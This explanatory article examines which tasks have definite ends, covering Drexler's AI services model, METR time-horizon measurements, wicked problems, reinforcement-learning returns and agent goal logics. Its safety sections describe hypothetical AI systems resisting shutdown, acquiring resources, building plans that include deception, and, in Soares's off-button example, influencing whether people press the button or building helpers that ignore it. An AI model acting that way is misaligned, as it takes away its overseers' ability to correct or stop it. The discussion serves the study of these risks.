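# Which Tasks Have Clear Success Criteria and a Definite End

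## The AI services proposal and its assumption that tasks end

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop and how people might use it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed the model and set it out most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk had pictured a single system, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), that improves itself and acts on the world to pursue its own goals. Drexler instead describes a pool of separate systems, each of which does a particular job for a client. The pool can be as general as any AGI because one of those jobs is building new services.

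The AI services proposal assumes that the jobs worth giving to a machine come to an end. Translating a letter does, but keeping a computer network safe from intruders has no obvious end. A goal with no state at which the work is over is a standing goal. A bounded task has a stated result, a time limit and a resource limit. How much useful work the services model covers depends largely on how far people can turn standing goals into bounded tasks.

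### What counts as a service

Drexler's basic definition is short. Services are tasks that a system performs for a client, and the client may be a person or another program. He adds that services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, made that remark into an explicit definition, on which a service is an AI system that does some task and keeps within bounds on three things: the result, the resources and the time. (Drexler's wording makes the service the task. The summary makes it the system that does the task, which is the handier usage.)

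Each of the three bounds rules out a different way for a job to run on. A bounded result is something the system can hand over, and the job is done once it exists. Bounded resources limit the computing power, money and anything else the system may use. Bounded time means the job stops at a deadline, whether or not the result is ready.

The definition sets no limit on intelligence or knowledge. It also allows agents, in the sense of systems that plan and act towards a goal. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* at a 2018 conference in London, Drexler counted self-driving cars and systems that carry out military tactics as both agents and services. They are services because their goals are bounded.

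Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. He treats a system that translates a German sentence into English as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. The task ends once the system produces the English sentence, and translating the next sentence is a new task.

Suppose the translator gets much better. Translating a chemistry textbook well is easier with a knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well takes knowledge of history and an understanding of human motives, so a very strong translator might know more about the world than any person does. Its task would still be to translate the current sentence. Drexler argues that the scope of the goal stays the same however much intelligence the system applies to it. A translation company could run such a system for decades, over billions of sentences, without the system ever having a goal that lasted longer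 than one sentence.

Drexler generalises from this pattern, writing that the services model suggests that "essentially all practical tasks are (or can be)" bounded in scope and duration. Much existing work is a counterexample to the claim that practical tasks are bounded. The claim that they can be bounded means that somebody can recast an endless job as a series of finite ones and still get what they wanted from it. Drexler supports this second claim by listing the smaller jobs that make up the delivery of a service, such as consulting the user and checking quality. He is more cautious elsewhere in the same report, where he calls it an open question how wide a range of tasks can follow the translation model.

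Three cases are harder tests of the claim than translation. Running a company includes tasks that end, such as contracts and product launches, but somebody has to keep deciding what the company should do next. Keeping a system secure never ends, because attackers can always try something new, though Drexler lists computer security among his proposed AI services. Advancing a research field has no final result, and nobody can specify a discovery that hasn't yet been imagined. Drexler thinks that technological progress, on close inspection, consists of many loosely connected research tasks, each of them bounded.

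### Why an ending matters for safety

The safety argument starts from instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Drexler lists the five that Bostrom discusses: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to cure every disease and an agent that wants to collect every stamp will both fail if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to avoid shutdown, even without ill will towards people. Drexler accepts the reasoning but points to a condition in Bostrom's text, that the agent's final goals "concern the future". He takes the argument to cover only goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole job is one sentence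 gains nothing from seizing a data centre or from still being switched on next week. Such steps would waste time and computing power, and developers who train the system for both quality and efficiency would tend to train them away. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which implies that even an extremely capable system could have a small goal that soon ends.

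A narrow subject is not enough to get this result. Drexler recalls a remark from around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess ends, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort, so a limit on resources matters as much as the game's ending. The LessWrong summary adds an exception to the argument, that a bounded service may still pursue the usual subgoals where they help before the bound arrives. Translating one sentence leaves no room for this, but a month-long task with a company credit card leaves some, so the argument gradually weakens as tasks get longer.

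A service can also finish on time and deliver something dangerous. In the discussion under the summary, Wei Dai imagined someone asking a planning service for a plan to cure cancer and letting machines carry it out without human review. He asked why the service's being bounded would stop the plan from including deception, or worse. Rohin Shah replied that the troublesome subgoals would then belong to the plan, not to the service. He thought this made them easier to deal with but admitted that he couldn't really say why. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A definite end limits what a system has reason to do to keep itself running, but a checker, meaning whoever or whatever judges the result, still has to examine the output. Drexler expects that human organisations, and AI agents that employ services, may go on pursuing Bostrom's instrumental goals vigorously.

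### Systems that have to decide when to stop

A translator of the kind Drexler describes stops because it takes one input and returns one output. The AI agents in use in late 2026 run in a loop instead. A person gives the AI model an instruction and access to some tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This cycle, called the agent loop, continues until the model signals that the work is finished or something outside the model halts it, such as a spending cap or a person's decision to stop it.

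Nothing in the loop sets an end, and a run can last for hours or days, so when to stop has become a practical question. An agent that stops too early leaves the job unfinished, while one that stops too late wastes money and may spoil work that was already good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own agents, reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An agent's announcement that it has finished is not enough to show that the job is done. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, a press report on the same figures, notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

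### How long a task AI systems can complete

The standard measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's horizon is the human time at which its fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though its own run may be much shorter.

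Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the second number literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long humans would take. By November METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, but measurement was still difficult. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

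In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped the assumption that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a human. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but the data needed to test this were lacking.

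In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he fitted a flexible curve instead and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

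Estimates from work inside companies are lower than the benchmark results. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The estimated rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

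At a stricter success rate of 80%, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for vague instructions and faulty tools. He estimates that METR-style horizons, extrapolated from a general index of model capability, are 41 and 33 times as long. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation with companies' internal records, and because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain only by differences in how human time is measured.

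Part of the explanation is which tasks get into a benchmark. Naam argues that the need to judge success mechanically favors cut-and-dried work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks have a definite end, since the model stops once it hands over a design or a score, but neither has an automatic test of whether the result is good.

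METR's time horizon measurement doesn't cover standing goals, such as keeping a network secure, because it depends on how long a person takes to finish a task. A longer horizon is evidence that AI systems can complete longer bounded tasks, but it can't be extrapolated to work that has no completion time.

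## Endpoints, success criteria and stopping conditions

In ordinary speech, "done" can mean several things, so people would call the task of designing an AI evaluation done once a model hands over a design, even a worthless one. An endpoint is a state after which further work on the task has no value. A success criterion is a test of whether the result is good enough. A stopping condition is a rule that halts the process, whether or not it has succeeded.

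Replacing a light bulb usually involves an endpoint, a success criterion and a stopping condition. The endpoint is when the new bulb is in place, because more work on it would be pointless. The success criterion is that the bulb lights when someone flicks the switch. The stopping condition may be a time limit, such as an hourly electrician's agreement to leave at noon. Because small household jobs tend to combine the three, people rarely need to distinguish them.

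### Each can exist without the others

A proof of a given theorem has an exact success criterion. If a mathematician writes the proof in a formal language, a computer program can check it line by line and accept or reject it. A computer could also search for a proof by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. If a proof exists, this search will find it and halt. If none exists, the search will run forever, and however long it has run, its failure so far doesn't show whether the statement has no proof or only a very long one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. An exact success criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will end, so someone has to set a time limit separately.

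If an essay is due at noon on Friday, the deadline is a stopping condition but not an endpoint, because another day of work would nearly always improve the essay. A teacher may mark it later, but the deadline would stop the writing even if nobody read the essay.

Patrolling a warehouse has no endpoint. The end of a shift is a stopping condition for the individual guard, but another guard takes over because the warehouse still needs guarding. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at different times, can express ongoing goals like this one exactly. The owner can test a guard's diligence by checking whether the guard visited every door on schedule, but a thief could still get in between visits.

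An endpoint can also exist without a test or a stopping rule. A crew clearing an old minefield reaches the endpoint when it removes the last mine, but it cannot tell which mine is the last. A week without a find could mean that the field is clear or that the detector is missing something, so without a stopping rule the crew could search an empty field indefinitely. A workable contract therefore specifies a condition the crew can check, such as having searched the whole area to a fixed depth.

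Whether a task has an endpoint also depends on what the client wants. Cleaning the kitchen for tonight's guests has an endpoint, but keeping the kitchen clean doesn't, even though the scrubbing is the same. Much ordinary work has no endpoint under this strict definition, because each extra hour adds less value than the last but always adds some. The worker has to judge whether that value justifies the time.

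### Problems without a stopping rule

In public policy, the best-known claim that some problems lack both an endpoint and a test of success comes from Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they attacked the idea that experts could solve social problems the way engineers solve technical ones. They called problems with clear goals and rules "tame" and gave chess as an example. They thought most problems of social policy were "wicked", meaning intractable rather than immoral.

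Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, list the ten features that define a wicked problem. Four of them bear directly on whether work can finish:

- The problem has no definite formulation.
- It has no stopping rule.
- Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
- No immediate or ultimate test of a solution exists.

Other claims about wicked problems are that attempts to solve them may have irreversible effects, that each is essentially unique, and that each may be a symptom of another problem.

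The problem of reducing crime in a city has no definite end. One official may blame unemployment and another poor street lighting, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Unemployment has causes of its own, so the officials can always look for deeper causes. A chess player who finds checkmate knows that the problem is solved, whereas the officials stop when the money runs out or a new mayor takes office.

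Rittel and Webber used "stopping rule" to mean a rule within the problem itself by which the solver can recognise that the solution is complete. This differs from a stopping condition. Wicked problems lack an endpoint, in the terms used here, but they have many stopping conditions, because budgets and elections often halt work on them.

The claim about tests concerns consequences, which can change over time. A new road may shorten journeys in its first year but draw in extra traffic over the next ten, so a verdict after one year could be wrong, and no later year is obviously the right time for a final one. People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Rittel and Webber held that a society whose members hold different values has no "undisputable public good" to measure a policy against.

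According to Pesch and Vermaas, Rittel and Webber considered wickedness intrinsic to a problem, so better planning methods could not remove it. This challenges Drexler's claim that people can make essentially all practical tasks bounded. A city can commission a six-month study of its bus routes, but finishing that study and a hundred others would not solve urban transport. Drexler can reasonably reply that the studies need only be useful to the city, which will decide for itself what to commission next, but he would then be conceding that the larger goal stays open.

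Several later authors reject the category. In *Wicked Problems* (2023), the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos object that the definition is too vague to classify problems, because it covers all social problems if read broadly and almost none if read narrowly. They also argue that Rittel and Webber were wrong to contrast social policy with science. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' summary of their case, *The wicked, wicked problems*, Rittel and Webber compared social policy with a simplified picture of engineering, but the natural sciences also have problems that are hard to define and lack clear tests. One of their examples is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Disagreements about how to model it look technical but have large moral and political consequences.

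Arrhenius and Roussos add that Rittel and Webber were too pessimistic about social science. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics, used field experiments to study which measures reduce poverty. Such an experiment can show whether a given measure raised incomes in certain villages by a set date.

Other work suggests that wicked problems don't form a separate class. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few, if any, policy problems as having every attribute on the list. Newman and Head, in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific evidence is central to the debate, and concluded that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject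 the notion of wickedness on philosophical and practical grounds.

These objections are strong against "wicked" as a label for a kind of problem. They are much weaker against the individual features, and Peters and Tarpey themselves think that knowing which attributes a problem has can help in understanding it. It seems better to ask about each feature separately. A field experiment on poverty has a test and a finishing date, but reducing poverty has no endpoint, however many experiments succeed. The same questions apply outside government. Pesch and Vermaas mention the practice of releasing digital products unfinished and adjusting them in response to users, which postpones the final version indefinitely. Each release can have a date and a set of tests, though the product as a whole has no endpoint.

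### Episodic and continuing tasks

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, distinguishes mathematically between episodic tasks, which end, and continuing tasks, which go on. A system called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step *t* it takes an action, then receives a reward $R_{t+1}$. The agent learns to maximize the return, which is a total of its future rewards. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines this total differently for the two kinds of task.

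An episodic task consists of separate runs, each of which finishes in a terminal state at some time *T*. A game of chess is an example, since the pieces go back to their starting squares before the next game. The return is a finite sum:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

A continuing task has no final time step *T*, so the plain sum of rewards can be infinite. Suppose a patrol earns a reward of 1 for each night without a theft and 0 otherwise. One way of patrolling prevents theft on 99 nights in 100, and another on 50 in 100. Over an unlimited future both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show that the first way is better.

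Discounting fixes this by giving later rewards less weight. The designer picks a number γ (gamma) that is at least 0 and less than 1, and multiplies each reward by a higher power of γ the further off it is:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

If the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, it is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Now suppose that rewards are not discounted, but after each one the agent has a 1% chance of receiving no more. Its expected total is exactly the same as the discounted sum. In expectation, then, discounting the rewards of an endless task is mathematically equivalent to having the task end at an unknown time. The drawback is that distant rewards hardly count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

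The alternative is to maximize the average reward per step. For a policy π, meaning a rule by which the agent chooses its actions, the average is

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid \pi\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The two patrols now score 0.99 and 0.50. Sutton and Barto prefer this approach for large continuing problems, and a section of their textbook has the title "Deprecating the Discounted Setting". One reason is that if a designer averages the discounted return over the situations a policy meets in the long run, the answer is r(π)/(1 − γ). Changing γ then rescales every policy's score and leaves their order the same. The average has a blind spot of its own, because any finite stretch of time disappears from it. A patrol that let thieves empty the warehouse every night for a year and then performed perfectly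 forever would score 1.

A designer can use either formula to compare two methods of doing work that never ends. This comparison is a kind of success criterion, but it doesn't give the work an endpoint.

The same physical task can be treated as episodic or continuing. In a common exercise, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The designer can start a new episode each time the pole falls and give a reward of 1 for every step before that, or treat balancing as one continuing task and give a penalty for each fall. In the episodic version, the terminal state is a failure, so the end of a run doesn't mean the task is complete. Designers often also cap the length of a run, for instance at 500 steps. Gymnasium, a widely used software library for such exercises, marks runs that reach a terminal state differently from runs that hit a time limit. If the training program treats the cap as a terminal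 state, the agent learns to expect no reward after step 500, even though the pole may still be upright.

### Filling a cauldron

Even a task with an obvious endpoint can go on forever if the agent is built to maximize its chance of success. The standard illustration is in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk at Google. It is based on a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Yudkowsky (2016) had used the same task a year earlier in the talk *AI Alignment*.

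Mickey gives the broom a scoring function that returns 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He adds a program that estimates the expected score of each available action and picks one that scores highly. The goal looks modest because overfilling the cauldron earns no extra points. In the film, the broom keeps going until it has flooded the workshop, and Soares argues that a capable system running this program might well do the same.

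The broom keeps fetching water because it can only estimate whether the cauldron is full. If it assigns probability *p* to "full", its expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so maximizing the score means making *p* as large as possible. Even at 99.9%, some doubt remains. Soares suggests that the cauldron may have a leak, or that "full" may require water slightly above the brim. Suppose each further bucket halves the doubt, from 0.1% to 0.05% and so on. After ten more buckets the doubt is about one in a million, and an eleventh would still improve the expected score. Since the scoring function doesn't penalize using water, taking time or wetting the floor, fetching another bucket always has a higher expected score than stopping, even though the task itself ends when the water reaches the brim.

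One repair is to set a probability threshold. The designer tells the program to accept any plan that it estimates has at least a 99% chance of success, and to halt once its estimate reaches that figure. A plan with a 99.9999% chance is then no better than one with 99%, so the program has no reason to keep seeking more certainty. But the threshold is only a minimum. A plan that fills the cauldron by diverting a river also passes, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a bucket. The rule also depends on the program's own estimate, which may be wrong. If the cauldron leaks so badly that no plan gets beyond 95%, the program never reaches the threshold and needs some other reason to stop. The wording matters too, because an agent instructed to maximize its chance of meeting the threshold has an open-ended goal again.

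An effort limit makes the broom halt even if the cauldron leaks. If the cauldron holds ten buckets and the designer allows 20, the broom will halt after at most 20, and anyone relying on it can plan around that. But the limit doesn't make the broom stop once the cauldron is full. If the broom is still maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full, it will pour in the first ten buckets and then use the other ten to reduce its remaining doubt, spilling much of that water on the floor. A limit set too low leaves the cauldron partly empty. The designer also has to decide what counts as effort. A limit on buckets doesn't stop the broom from enchanting a second broom, and one easy action, such as opening a sluice gate, can have effects that go on long after the program has halted.

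The two rules work better together. A program that halts at the threshold or the limit, whichever comes first, always stops, usually without wasting much. But neither rule protects the workshop. Soares listed a few of the terms missing from Mickey's scoring function, including −10 if the workshop floods and −1,000,000 if someone dies, and added that there would be "a whole lot more". Yudkowsky considered subtracting a general penalty for the agent's impact on the world, which would avoid the need for a complete list, but found that the obvious definitions of impact fail. Counting everything the agent affects is useless because gravity connects every particle to every other. Penalizing any difference from what would have happened without the agent could reward the agent for curing a patient's cancer and then making sure the patient still dies.

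Soares also considered a stopping condition that a person controls, an off button. As in Bostrom's argument, a broom that can foresee a shutdown has a reason to prevent it. If the broom gets a point for being suspended whenever the button is on, it has an incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button. A more elaborate scoring function balances the two cases so that the broom gains nothing by causing either one. Soares and Yudkowsky both report that such a broom would act as if nobody would ever press the button, and might build helpers that ignore it. A budget that ordinary software enforces from outside avoids some of these problems, as long as the agent can't change the software.

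The argument applies fully only to systems that maximize an expected score, and the language models behind today's AI agents need not compare every available action that way. But developers train these models on scores, and a score that rewards success and ignores effort could favour the extra bucket. Soares also warns that a larger system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that each maximize something of their own, such as efficient use of memory, and the limit on the overall goal may not restrain them.

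### Ten everyday tasks

The table sorts some familiar jobs by whether they have an endpoint and how someone could check them. The answers are for the ordinary version of each job, and a more exact instruction could change several of them. Whether a job has an endpoint is a poor guide to how easy it is to check. Keeping a kitchen clean never ends, but anyone can see at a glance whether it is clean. Choosing a pension fund takes an afternoon, and it may take decades to judge whether the choice was good.

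| Task | Is there an endpoint? | Can anyone check success? | How soon? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a crossword | Yes, a correct grid | Yes | When the answers appear | The solver |
| Repair a dripping tap | Yes, no more drips | Yes | Within an hour | Anyone in the house |
| Find a lost ring | Yes, if the ring still exists | Yes for a find, but an empty search proves little | At once, on a find | The owner |
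| Translate a letter | Yes, an accurate translation | Mostly, though style is a matter of taste | Within hours | Someone who reads both languages |
| File a tax return | Yes, a correct return | Partly | Sums at once, other errors perhaps years later | Software, then the tax office |
| Write an essay by Friday | No, only a deadline | Partly, since teachers disagree | Days or weeks | A teacher |
| Choose a pension fund | Yes, the saver's choice | Partly, since luck affects the result | Decades | The saver |
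| Keep a kitchen clean | No | Yes, at any given moment | At once | Anyone who looks |
| Patrol a warehouse | No | Partly, since a quiet night proves little | The next morning | The owner |
| Ease a town's traffic | No | Partly, since people want different things | Years | Planners, drivers and residents |

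## Achievement goals and maintenance goals

An achievement goal is a goal to bring about a state once, such as solving a crossword, which ends when the puzzle is complete. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true over time, such as keeping a kitchen clean, which has no definite end. People who write software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals, use these terms. They have had to make the difference exact because an agent needs a rule for when to stop working on a goal.

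Sifakis (2026) makes the same distinction in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, using different terms. A self-driving car has the transient goal of reaching its destination, which it can drop on arrival, and the invariant goal of avoiding collisions, which it never completes. He argues that an agent has to pursue both kinds together. A car could avoid every collision by staying in the garage, but it would never reach its destination.

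### Finishing a plan and achieving a goal

Much of the work on goal types concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that store beliefs (statements they treat as true), goals, and plans for reaching those goals. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) classified the goals that programmers had given to such agents. A perform goal is to carry out some action, while the other types concern states of the world or of the agent's knowledge. An achievement goal is about a single state, and a maintenance goal is about every state over a period of time.

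An achievement goal has a success condition and often a failure condition, and the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes either holds. Finishing a plan does not necessarily achieve the goal, so if neither condition holds afterward, the agent makes another plan and tries again.

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) describes what happened to Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997. Mission control sent it a day's commands: back up to a rock named Soufflé, place the spectrometer on it, take measurements, then drive to another rock. The rover did not position itself correctly, so the spectrometer collected no useful data, and the rover could not visit Soufflé again. Sojourner was following a list of actions, whereas an agent with the goal "Soufflé explored" would have had a condition to check before it drove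 away. Harland and colleagues also give the goal a failure condition, that dusk arrives and the rock is still unexplored, so the goal ends that day whether or not it succeeds.

### Writing goals as formulas

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues express the goal types in linear temporal logic, a version of the temporal logic that can describe a warehouse patrol. It treats the future as an endless sequence of states, one for each step of time, and a statement *p* is either true or false in each state. The goal types need three operators:

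- $\Diamond p$, "eventually *p*", means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- $\Box p$, "always *p*", means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$, "*p* until *q*", means that *q* becomes true at some step and that *p* is true at every step before it.

An achievement goal is written $\Diamond p$, and a maintenance goal is written $\Box p$. A goal to maintain $p$ until $q$ happens is written $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$. "Until" is stricter here than in ordinary English, because $q$ must eventually happen. If a shopkeeper promises to stay open until the last customer leaves, and one customer never leaves, most people would say that the shopkeeper kept the promise by staying open forever, but the formula would be false.

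Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, combined these operators into goals that fit everyday work better. Their example is a program that manages someone's diary. Booking a meeting looks like an achievement goal, which ends once the meeting is in everybody's diary. But diaries change, and the user wants the participants to remain available until the meeting takes place. This is a goal to achieve and then maintain:

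$$\Diamond(\text{scheduled} \wedge (\text{available}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{meeting occurs}))$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". If a key participant drops out, the program has to negotiate a new time. Another of their goals is not to book travel until someone approves the budget, which is a maintain-until goal whose condition is a negative one. It also has a repeating form, in which the same restriction applies every time the money runs out:

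$$\Box(\text{no money} \rightarrow (\neg\text{book travel}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{budget approved}))$$

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Each round of this goal ends when the approval comes through, but the goal itself continues because the money can run out again.

An agent in this scheme handles a complicated formula by turning it into plain achievement and maintenance goals at the right moments. For the meeting, it first adopts a goal to achieve the booking and, once the booking exists, a goal to maintain availability. Dastani and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies the formula, assuming that the plain goals work. In particular, they assume that once the agent starts maintaining a condition, the condition never becomes false. No diary program can guarantee this, since participants fall ill. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk outlined the same idea earlier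 in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, where they mention a weaker assumption that would let the condition lapse briefly.

### What a finite record can settle

The formulas describe an endless future, but anyone checking a goal has only a finite record of events so far. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a three-valued logic for such records. A formula is true if it would hold however events continued, false if it would fail however they continued, and undetermined otherwise.

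A finite record can confirm a claim of the form "eventually *p*" but cannot refute it. For example, "the bridge will eventually open" becomes true for good on opening day. Until then it is undetermined, however late the builders are, because the bridge could open tomorrow. The reverse holds for "always *p*". One collapse makes "the bridge will never collapse" false for good, but a bridge that has stood for a hundred years may still fall.

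A finite record can confirm or refute an "until" goal, which requires *p* to hold until *q* happens. As *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) points out, a record in which *p* has held at every step and *q* has not yet happened neither confirms nor refutes the goal. The next step could bring *q*, which confirms it, or neither *p* nor *q*, which refutes it.

| Goal | Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
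|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve *p* | $\Diamond p$ | Yes, once *p* happens | No |
| Maintain *p* for ever | $\Box p$ | No | Yes, once *p* fails |
| Maintain *p* until *q* | $p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$ | Yes, if *p* lasts until *q* happens | Yes, if *p* fails before *q* happens |
| Achieve *p*, then maintain *r* until *q* | $\Diamond(p \wedge (r\,\mathcal{U}\,q))$ | Yes, after one complete success | No, because a later attempt may succeed |
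| Repair every breach of *p* | $\Box(\neg p \rightarrow \Diamond p)$ | No | No |

The last row is van Riemsdijk and colleagues' formula for a maintenance goal in which the agent waits for things to go wrong and then fixes them. No finite record can show whether such a goal has been met or violated. Suppose a council promises to repair every street lamp that goes dark, but sets no deadline. If a lamp has been dark for ten years, the council may still repair it tomorrow, and if the council has repaired every lamp so far, it may never repair the next one.

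A deadline guarantees a definite answer for both achievement and maintenance goals. "The bridge opens within 500 days" and "the bridge carries traffic on each of the next 500 days" can both be settled by day 500. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), a technical report on checking finite runs, explains that a run that has ended has no possible continuations, so the checker can evaluate the complete record. An achievement goal with a deadline succeeds as soon as its condition is met, but it fails only when time runs out, unless something makes success impossible sooner. A maintenance goal with a deadline fails at the first violation and otherwise succeeds at the end.

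This works only if someone can tell, at each step, whether *p* holds. It also changes the goal, because people who cross the bridge want it to stay up indefinitely, and no number of successful 500-day periods achieves that. The city can confirm that each period succeeded, but it must then start another.

### The life cycle of a goal

A BDI agent usually has several goals at once, so it needs rules for adopting, suspending and dropping them. Harland and colleagues describe these rules as transitions between a few states. A goal that the agent has adopted but not started is pending. When the agent activates an achievement goal, the goal moves to the active state, where the agent makes and carries out plans for it.

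An agent can suspend a goal and resume it later. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, illustrate this with a robot searching an area for survivors of an air crash. When it finds a survivor with a broken leg, it suspends the search, helps a second robot carry the survivor to base, and resumes searching. The situation may have changed by then, so an agent that resumes a goal has to check whether its old plan still makes sense.

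An agent can give up a goal by dropping or aborting it. If it drops the goal, it discards the goal and its plans at once. If it aborts the goal, it first does any necessary clean-up. For instance, a rover abandoning an experiment notifies mission control before it moves on. Agents also drop goals that have succeeded or failed, since nothing more needs to be done for them. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same states but notes that this model applies specifically to BDI agents. Today's language-model agents are built differently, but they can also put a job aside or abandon it halfway through.

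A maintenance goal has an extra state, called monitoring, which it enters after activation. In this state, the agent carries out no plan for the goal and only checks the condition. If the condition fails, the goal becomes active and the agent adopts an achievement goal to restore it. When the repair succeeds, the maintenance goal returns to monitoring.

An agent has reason to drop an achievement goal once its condition is true, but not a maintenance goal. Once the rover has explored Soufflé, it no longer needs the goal of exploring it. When its battery is full, it still needs the goal of keeping the battery charged, because otherwise it would do nothing the next time the charge ran low. In the program code that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose, an achievement goal has a rule for dropping it when it succeeds or fails. Their maintenance goal has rules for starting work when the condition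 is false and pausing work when it is true, but no rule for dropping the goal. Harland and colleagues give their rover's battery goal a success condition that can never be true, and only a hardware failure of the battery would end it.

Each repair in this scheme is an achievement goal and can end. The checking continues indefinitely, but it may take little work compared with the repairs. This resembles Drexler's idea of recasting an endless job as a series of finite ones, except that something has to stay in place to detect when the next job is due.

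Suspending a maintenance goal therefore carries a risk that suspending a search does not. In the model in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022), an agent that suspends such a goal stops checking the condition and abandons any repair in progress, so a breach goes unnoticed until the agent resumes the goal. The article explains that a maintenance goal "succeeds" in an unusual sense, when its purpose has elapsed. For example, the goal of keeping people free for a meeting succeeds when the meeting takes place.

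### Repairing a breach and predicting one

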